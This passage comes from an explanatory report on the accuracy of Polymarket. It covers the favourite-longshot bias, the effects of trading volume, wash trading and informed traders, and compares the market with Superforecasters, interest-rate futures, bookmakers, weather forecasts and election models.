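Crypto and politics show the favourite-longshot bias whether results are weighted by dollar or by contract, but sports doesn't show it under either weighting. Cheap sports shares made a profit, which could easily be luck, and they show no sign of the usual loss. In finance, the bias is strong when weighted by dollar but almost absent when weighted by contract, so it probably comes from a small number of heavily traded contracts. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found the same overall bias on Kalshi, using data from more than 300,000 contracts.

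Weather is the only subject where long shots clearly lose under one weighting and clearly gain under the other. This may be partly because the errors in weather prices change during the day. In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Shouchen Qiu and Huaijun Qiu followed contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each day's event group usually has 7 to 11 contracts, one for each temperature range. Their full sample covers 2,189 event groups from December 2025 to July 2026, and they measured the bias on the 1,585 that ended by May.

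Two days before the day's temperature peak, shares below 10 cents were about 0.9 points too expensive. That error shrank as the peak approached, and between nine and three hours before it these shares were slightly too cheap. Favourites, which Qiu and Qiu defined as shares between 75 and 95 cents, were badly mispriced in the last 12 hours. Six hours before the peak they were about 10 points too expensive, so a share at 85 cents paid out roughly 75% of the time. Overpriced favourites are the reverse of the usual bias, but they match the overconfident weather prices Le found on Kalshi.

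The two researchers suggest that traders spread their attention over many outcomes early on, then become too sure of the one that looks likely, but they haven't tested this. In July, betting against these favourites would have returned 51% after fees. That figure comes from only 184 trades, its interval runs from about 2% to 103%, and it excludes the gap between buying and selling prices. The forecasts still improved overall towards the peak, because most of the other prices were close to right.

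### What could cause the bias

The errors are largest in the middle of the price range, and sports, with more than half of all contracts, doesn't show the usual pattern. Both findings are evidence against one explanation, that people misjudge odds and treat unlikely events as likelier than they are. If that were the cause, the errors should be largest at the extremes and appear in every subject. Misjudgement may still explain the errors at 35 and 60 cents.

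Others attribute the bias to people who knowingly accept a poor average return for a small chance of a big win. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked for such people by ranking accounts by how strongly they had favoured long shots over the previous six months. The top tenth supplied 26.6% of the money spent on long shots in the following month. They lost 22% on those purchases, while everyone else lost 20% on theirs.

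Habitual buyers of long shots don't bear a disproportionate share of the losses, which the researchers count against the explanation. But if those buyers push prices up, everyone who buys at the higher prices should lose at about the same rate. The test is therefore stronger evidence against a small group of unusually bad gamblers than against a taste for risk.

Tied-up money could also keep long shots too expensive. A trader who thinks a 3-cent Yes share is worth only 1 cent can buy No at 97 cents and expect to earn 2 cents, but that return of about 2% is poor if settlement is a year away. In some event groups where only one outcome can win, Polymarket lets the same dollar back shares in all the outcomes, so betting against a long shot takes less cash. Losses on long shots were larger in those groups, at 7.8% against 5.9% by contract and 25.8% against 9.8% by dollar, whereas they should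 have been smaller if cash were the obstacle. This is weak evidence because the comparison involves different kinds of events and the intervals overlap. It also does not test how much the length of the wait matters.

Inexperience explains little of the losses on long shots. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe divided accounts into five groups by their past activity and time on the platform, and all five lost money on long shots. The least experienced group lost 38% and the most experienced lost 22%. Among purchases of the same contract in the same week at nearly the same price, the most experienced accounts did only 0.8 points better than average.

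The way people bought made a bigger difference. Measured by contract, buyers who accepted a seller's offer lost 31% on long shots, while buyers who posted an offer and waited lost 3.5%. Measured by dollar, the losses were closer, at 22% and 18%. Some of the loss may therefore be the cost of buying immediately, and the midpoint price that Polymarket displays may be more accurate than the returns suggest.

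### Does more trading make prices better?

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the worst long-shot prices in the busiest contracts, even though gaps between buying and selling prices tend to be wider where few people trade. They sorted purchases into four groups by how much money each contract had attracted in earlier months. Long shots lost between 4% and 7% in the three quieter groups and 29% in the busiest. The paper gives no uncertainty intervals for these figures, and a few huge events may account for much of the difference.

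Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, examined volume and accuracy in an essay for Asterisk (2026). He began with about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026. He calls this every contract on both platforms, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe counted 615,000 on Polymarket alone, so he may have counted some event groups as single contracts.

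Schwarz then removed subjects he considered never useful. On Polymarket these included sports, crypto, weather, awards, share prices and company earnings. From the remaining 13,500 contracts, AI tools selected 6,797 that might inform a decision or help someone understand the news. Of these, 5,703 had settled. He scored their prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement.

Higher volume went with better accuracy only among contracts that lasted 90 days or more, about a quarter of the sample. The link wasn't statistically significant for shorter contracts, though a weak one may exist. Accuracy on the questions Schwarz considers useful improved until early 2025 and has not improved since. Their median volume fell from $81,000 around the 2024 election to $42,000. Schwarz concludes that the boom in sports and crypto betting isn't consistently benefiting these questions.

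Schwarz is especially critical of contracts on AI. There are dozens of these, with $25 million in volume, on questions such as which company will have the top model on a certain date. He believes many people would want good forecasts of this kind, but he considers the existing contracts too poorly designed to inform decisions. He thinks Kalshi's weekly contracts on the best AI cover too short a period, and they settle according to Arena, a ranking based on users' votes that he says experts don't find credible. His complaint is about the questions, not the accuracy of the prices. He also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since his company provides AI forecasters.

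### Easy and hard questions

Schwarz's result for shorter contracts seems to conflict with Alex McCullough's dashboard, where contracts with more than $1 million in volume had a Brier score less than half that of all contracts. Differences in how hard the contracts are to predict could produce either result, even if volume has no effect on accuracy. High-volume contracts look more accurate if most of them are on hopeless candidates, and less accurate if they are on close elections while the low-volume contracts are on hopeless candidates.

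*Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (Mancino, Sevim and colleagues, 2026) covers 679 of Polymarket's largest contracts. It ranks them by popularity, based on volume, number of trades and number of traders. It counts a contract as well calibrated if its price seven days before settlement was within 25 points of the outcome. Of the 171 most popular contracts, 19 (11%) failed this test, compared with 29% of the others. But those 19 contracts accounted for 22% of all the money traded in the sample.

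The test mostly measures how hard a question is. A price of 60 cents fails whether or not the event happens, even if the true chance is 60%. The contract on Donald Trump winning the 2024 election, with $818 million in trades, counts as a failure because it was priced at 67 cents a week before he won. Mancino and colleagues acknowledge that any forecaster would have struggled with most of these questions. Another problem is that total volume includes trades made after the price was recorded. A surprise can bring a rush of trading to a contract whose earlier price was badly wrong.

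Studies that hold the question fixed avoid much of this difficulty. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, followed the 2024 presidential election over ten months. As volume grew, the prices of related contracts became more consistent with each other, and the effect of a trade of a given size on the price fell more than tenfold. One election can't show whether more trading also made the prices more accurate.

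*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares Kalshi's prices with forecasts of the same races from the site FiveThirtyEight. Kalshi was less accurate only in thinly traded races for the House of Representatives. This is some of the better evidence that thin trading makes prices less accurate, but it comes from a single election on another platform.

The *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) found no detectable link between the number of trades and the Brier score across 1,019 contracts. Contracts with wider gaps between buying and selling prices had better scores. The paper suggests this is because well-informed specialists do most of the trading in some niche contracts. Wide gaps may also be more common where the outcome is easy to predict.

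Recorded volume can overstate how much interest a contract has attracted. In *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) valued 588 million Polymarket trades at $67 billion by counting every share at a dollar, but buyers in those trades paid only $24.6 billion.

Some of the trading is also wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with partners to create the appearance of activity. Fan and colleagues flagged 13.8% of the shares traded in the geopolitical contracts they studied as wash trading. Yash Kanoria of Columbia University, who helped develop the method they used, told Fortune (2025) that such trades add neither liquidity nor information. He and his co-authors stress that their figures for wash trading are estimates.

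### The informed minority

Many genuine trades may also add little information. In *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*, the economist Roberto Gomez-Cram describes a study he wrote with Theis Ingerslev Jensen and two other colleagues. The study covers 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025, according to The Jerusalem Post. The researchers compared the direction of each account's trades with random choices. About 3% of accounts made persistent profits, and their trades predicted both later prices and final outcomes. The majority supplied most of the volume without improving accuracy, and their losses paid for the minority's gains.

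Luck could put some accounts in the skilled group, but it can't explain the whole group. LeCompte, in *Wisdom of a Few?*, reports that 44% of the skilled traders still counted as skilled when the researchers checked them on data not used to select them, compared with about 3% expected by chance.

Akey and colleagues are more doubtful that skill explains profits. They found that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, but that success persisted only modestly from month to month and might reflect which accounts remain in the sample. The winners tended to post offers and wait, while the losers accepted other people's offers. In a paper summarised in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Della Vedova found that more accurate traders were not more profitable, because they usually bought after the price had adjusted to the news. Large profits are therefore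 not proof of better forecasts, and the most profitable accounts may not be the ones that make prices accurate.

Some informed traders may be insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective reports that 52% of long-shot bets in military markets won, and treats this as a sign of insider trading. That win rate is unusual, since cheap shares in politics lost money overall. Akey and colleagues think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of the largest winners.

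If a small minority of traders sets prices, a contract's accuracy depends more on whether any of them take part than on its total volume. They have little reason to trade when there is little money to win. If sellers offer only 200 shares at 10 cents below their true value, a trader who spots the mistake can expect to make $20, which may not justify the research. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of how online prediction markets overestimate people's chances of achieving their own goals, makes the general point that prices can stay distorted when few informed traders bet against the error.

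But informed traders can't always improve a price. In the geopolitical contracts that Fan and colleagues studied, a small group of large accounts earned most of the profit from betting on when events would happen. Yet once the researchers accounted for current prices, no group's trades helped predict whether an event would happen within the next few days.

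## Is Polymarket more accurate than expert forecasters and polls?

Polymarket did worse than professional forecasters on central bank decisions and slightly worse than bookmakers over one American football season. It roughly matched interest-rate futures. For many other subjects, nobody seems to have published a fair comparison.

Shayne Coplan said on 60 Minutes that Polymarket is "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now." A good score on Polymarket's own questions can't show that it is the most accurate, because a rival might have done better on them. Scores also depend on which questions are chosen and how far ahead the forecasts are made, so a fair test needs forecasts of the same events, recorded at the same times.

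### Central bank decisions

Good Judgment, a firm that sells forecasts by people it calls Superforecasters, ran such a test. Its method grew out of research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Chris Karvetski, its senior data scientist, compared the Superforecasters' and Polymarket's daily probabilities of an interest rate rise, hold or cut at 25 recent meetings of the US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan. He used every day on which both had a forecast, 1,756 in total.

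| Brier score | Superforecasters | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all days | 0.135 | 0.159 |
| Average over meetings | 0.102 | 0.126 |

The Superforecasters scored better than Polymarket on 76% of days. The second row averages the days within each meeting first, so meetings with a long run of forecasts don't get extra weight. Polymarket's score was about 18% worse by day and 24% worse by meeting.

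These 1,756 forecasts are not independent, just as linked contracts on one election are not. Each of the 25 meetings supplied about 70 forecasts, and central banks often respond to the same inflation. Karvetski gives no margin of error, so it is hard to tell how easily luck could produce a gap of 0.024. He also works for the company the result favours.

These scores aren't comparable with the yes/no scores for Polymarket as a whole. The usual Brier score for three outcomes adds up the squared differences between forecast and result for all three. If a forecaster gives 90% to a hold and 10% to a cut, and the bank holds, the score is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, twice the 0.01 that a yes/no question on the hold would give.

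Aaron Brown re-examined Good Judgment's data in a Bloomberg column (Advisor Perspectives, 2026). He found that betting $1 on the Superforecasters' side each time they disagreed with Polymarket would have made $477 on 6,393 bets, a 7.5% return, though he doesn't mention trading costs. Both the Superforecasters' forecasts and Polymarket's prices were too cautious at the extremes, since events given less than a 20% chance almost never happened and events given more than an 80% chance almost always did.

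Brown's best mixture of the two weighted the Superforecasters at 60% and Polymarket at 40%, and it beat both. If he chose the weights using the same data, the mixture was bound to do at least as well as either source alone. Still, the 40% weight suggests Polymarket's prices contained information the Superforecasters had missed.

### Interest-rate futures

Investors also bet on the Federal Reserve's decisions through federal funds futures, whose value depends on overnight interest rates. The exchange company CME converts the futures' prices into probabilities with its FedWatch tool. *Prediction Markets vs Futures Markets*, a University of Gothenburg thesis, compared FedWatch with Polymarket day by day for 26 Fed meetings from February 2023 to March 2026. It found no statistically significant difference in accuracy, though 26 meetings are too few to rule out a modest difference.

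Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Fed* says that Polymarket simply tracked futures prices in 2025. It also says that the Superforecasters would be about twice as accurate as either Polymarket or futures that year if the Fed cut rates in December, which it did. But the thesis, which covers a longer period, found that each market's moves sometimes helped predict the other's and that neither consistently led.

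Two forecasts of the same meeting may not cover quite the same question. Before the Fed's decision of 29 April 2026, Dune recorded a six-week gap between sources, which it attributes to the markets covering different questions. By the day before the decision, Kalshi, Polymarket and FedWatch were within one cent of each other.

*How Prediction Markets Priced the 2025 Fed Cut Path* (Armani, 2026) doesn't show whether Polymarket predicted the number of Fed cuts in 2025 more accurately than futures markets, because Armani had no futures prices for comparison. Polymarket's final estimate was 2.99 cuts, and the Fed made three, but that estimate is from 10 December, the day the Fed announced the third cut.

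### Economists' forecasts

The best comparison with economists covers Kalshi rather than Polymarket. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) compared Kalshi's prices with surveys and financial markets. In Brown's summary, Kalshi was about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of market expectations and Bloomberg's consensus of economists, and it beat the consensus on consumer price inflation. Fortune (2026) reports that the outcome Kalshi's traders considered most likely on the day before a Fed meeting was right every time from 2022 to June 2025, a significantly better record than futures. That record doesn't test whether the traders' probabilities were accurate.

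No published study appears to have made the same comparison between Polymarket and economists' consensus forecasts. The closest is *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy*, in which Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared Polymarket with the Cleveland Fed's nowcast, a running estimate of inflation before the official figure comes out. Polymarket lists a separate contract for each range of monthly inflation, so they fitted a bell curve to the prices and used its centre as the market's estimate.

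In the three months shown, Polymarket was closer to the official figure in December 2025 and February 2026, while in January both missed, in opposite directions. Three months are too few to rank the two, and Jia and colleagues say the market isn't uniformly better.

### Rival forecasting platforms

Servan-Schreiber claims that Hypermind, where people trade with play money for modest prizes, is about as accurate as Polymarket and Kalshi. His report also comes from a competitor, and unlike Karvetski, he did not use matched questions. Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119 over 1,141 questions, compared with 0.165 for Polymarket over 259 questions and 0.199 for Kalshi over 183. Another project had selected the Polymarket and Kalshi questions because they had close counterparts on other platforms.

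Sports questions had the worst scores on both betting platforms, and Hypermind lists very few of them. Servan-Schreiber therefore recalculated the scores as if all three platforms had Hypermind's mix of subjects, which gave 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. This adjustment does not account for differences within a subject, such as between a safe seat and a close race. He acknowledges that a conclusive test would need identically worded questions with matching times, and that such data are not available. Dan Schwarz of FutureSearch has also said that too few questions overlap between platforms.

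There also seems to be no matched test of Polymarket against Metaculus. Dickerson and colleagues found that prices agreed with how often events happened on four platforms, including these two, but that doesn't show which of the two is more accurate.

ForecastBench, a test for AI systems and people, does allow a comparison on the same questions, but it pools Polymarket with Metaculus, Manifold and Infer. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered its questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculates that their median forecast scored 0.083 on the 57 questions settled since, compared with 0.100 for the platforms' own forecasts (lower is better). The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.002 to 0.035, so the superforecasters' advantage is probably real but may be tiny.

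The superforecasters had seen each platform's forecast before giving their own, and one of them wrote that a market price of 36% seemed about right. The result therefore shows that skilled people could improve on a price they had seen, but not whether they would have beaten it without seeing it. Improving on prices is hard. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the prices.

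AI forecasters also rely on markets. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on Fed decisions. The system's written reasons for one forecast listed FedWatch and Polymarket as its starting points.

### Bookmakers

*Sportsbook Pricing vs. Prediction Markets*, a personal project published online, covers all 285 games of the 2025 NFL (American football) season. It averages the probabilities implied by seven bookmakers' odds, after scaling them to remove the profit margin that makes them add up to more than 100%. The bookmakers' average had a Brier score of 0.210, compared with 0.222 for both Polymarket and the broadcaster ESPN's statistical model.

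For the same games, the bookmakers' odds date from moments before kick-off, while Polymarket's contracts had opened weeks earlier. This may explain part of the gap, as acknowledged in the analysis, which also covers only one season. Still, the result fits Decker's finding that sports betting odds were the only alternative that prediction markets didn't consistently beat.

Past trading data do little to improve on Polymarket's sports prices. Jia and colleagues trained a model to correct Polymarket's basketball prices six hours before each game, using recent price moves, volume and the activity of individual accounts. The model didn't make the probabilities more accurate, and betting on its corrections lost money in 2026.

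### Weather forecasts

No matched test of Polymarket against weather forecasts appears to exist either. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* leaves that comparison to future work.

*Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (Crosier, 2026) is a careful test of Kalshi contracts on seven American cities, with 7,590 daily results. Crosier combined the prices for each temperature range into one average forecast. An hour after trading opened on the previous day, the market's typical error was 2.44°F, about 10% lower than the 2.70°F error of the best public forecast, the National Weather Service's National Blend of Models. The market had no advantage in Miami, where the weather is easier to predict.

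Traders can read every public forecast before they bet, and Crosier builds his argument on this. Let T be the temperature, M the market's forecast and F a public forecast. If traders make the best use of everything they know, including F, then:

E[(T − M)²] ≤ E[(T − F)²]

E stands for the long-run average. The market should do at least as well as any single forecast traders can copy, so beating one is only weak evidence of their own knowledge. The difference between the two sides measures what they add.

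Crosier also compared the market with a weighted combination of six public forecasts, and the market's advantage fell to about 3%. Anyone could therefore have closed most of the original gap with free data. Even when a market predicts the average temperature well, its probabilities can be too extreme, as Le found in Kalshi's weather contracts.

### Scientific questions

Many scientific contracts have no numerical expert forecast to compare them with. When hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket's price for the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year was 19%. The price had fallen to 5% by the time Scientific American published *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science*. Vaithi Arumugaswami, an infectious-disease researcher, called the chance of a global outbreak "very, very low" but gave no figure. Bill Hanage, an epidemiologist at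 Harvard, thinks such bets show something about how the public feels.

Climate contracts allow a comparison with expert forecasts. Polymarket gave 2026 a 34% chance of being the hottest year on record, while climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's projection gave 28%. He considers some of Polymarket's climate prices reasonably close to experts' estimates. Even if his 28% is exactly right, Polymarket's expected Brier score is only 0.0036 (0.06²) worse, so one year's result can't show which forecast was better.

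Polymarket also gave a 16% chance that a quantum computer would be able to break Bitcoin's cryptography by the end of 2027. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks that is probably too soon, although some specialists believe it could happen within a few years.

Richard Borghesi, who studies prediction markets at the University of South Florida, told Scientific American that they can supplement scientific models and expert judgement but not replace them. He thinks prices are less informative when traders lack specialist knowledge, and warns that a price may reflect passing sentiment or the wording of the contract. However, none of the researchers quoted reports a test in which experts beat Polymarket.

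### Polls and election models

Political traders use polls, just as weather traders use forecasts. Before the November 2026 US midterms, Democrats led the polls by about eight points, and Polymarket gave them a 94% chance of winning the House and a 72% chance of winning the Senate. Several political scientists told Croucher (2026), in *Midterm polls, prediction markets ride "blue wave" to death or glory*, that market prices largely reflect the polls. Yglesias (2026) likewise wrote in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?* that the markets didn't seem to add much to polling. Treating a poll lead and a high market price as separate evidence therefore partly counts the same polls twice.

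When the polls are wrong, the market can be wrong too. Polls had pointed to an easy win for Francesca Hong in Wisconsin's August primary, and both big prediction markets put her chance of winning at about 95%, but she lost (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin*). The forecaster Nate Silver said afterwards that he doesn't consider prediction markets a good substitute for polls.

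Traders can also be right when they disagree with the polls. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* shows that from mid-August 2024, markets consistently gave Donald Trump a higher chance than three poll-based models did, so the markets scored better when he won, though this was only one result. In the last weeks before the election, Polymarket's price for Trump averaged 2.4 points above Kalshi's, while one trader was reportedly building a position of more than $30 million on him.

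The midterms offered many more races. Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) reports a New York Times finding that, for most of the campaign, prediction markets did no better than election forecasts based on polls and other indicators. Markets did better near election day, as the polls and forecasts became stale.

*Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (McClure, 2026) compared Polymarket with Silver's model on the day before the vote, when markets should have had that advantage. Across 415 House districts, Polymarket's Brier score was 0.0249 and the model's was 0.0285 (lower is better). The difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so it could be chance, especially because a national swing affects many districts at once. In 289 of the districts, the two scores differed by less than 0.001. In Silver's own comparison of projected Senate margins over time, models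 reflected the Democratic wave before the markets did.
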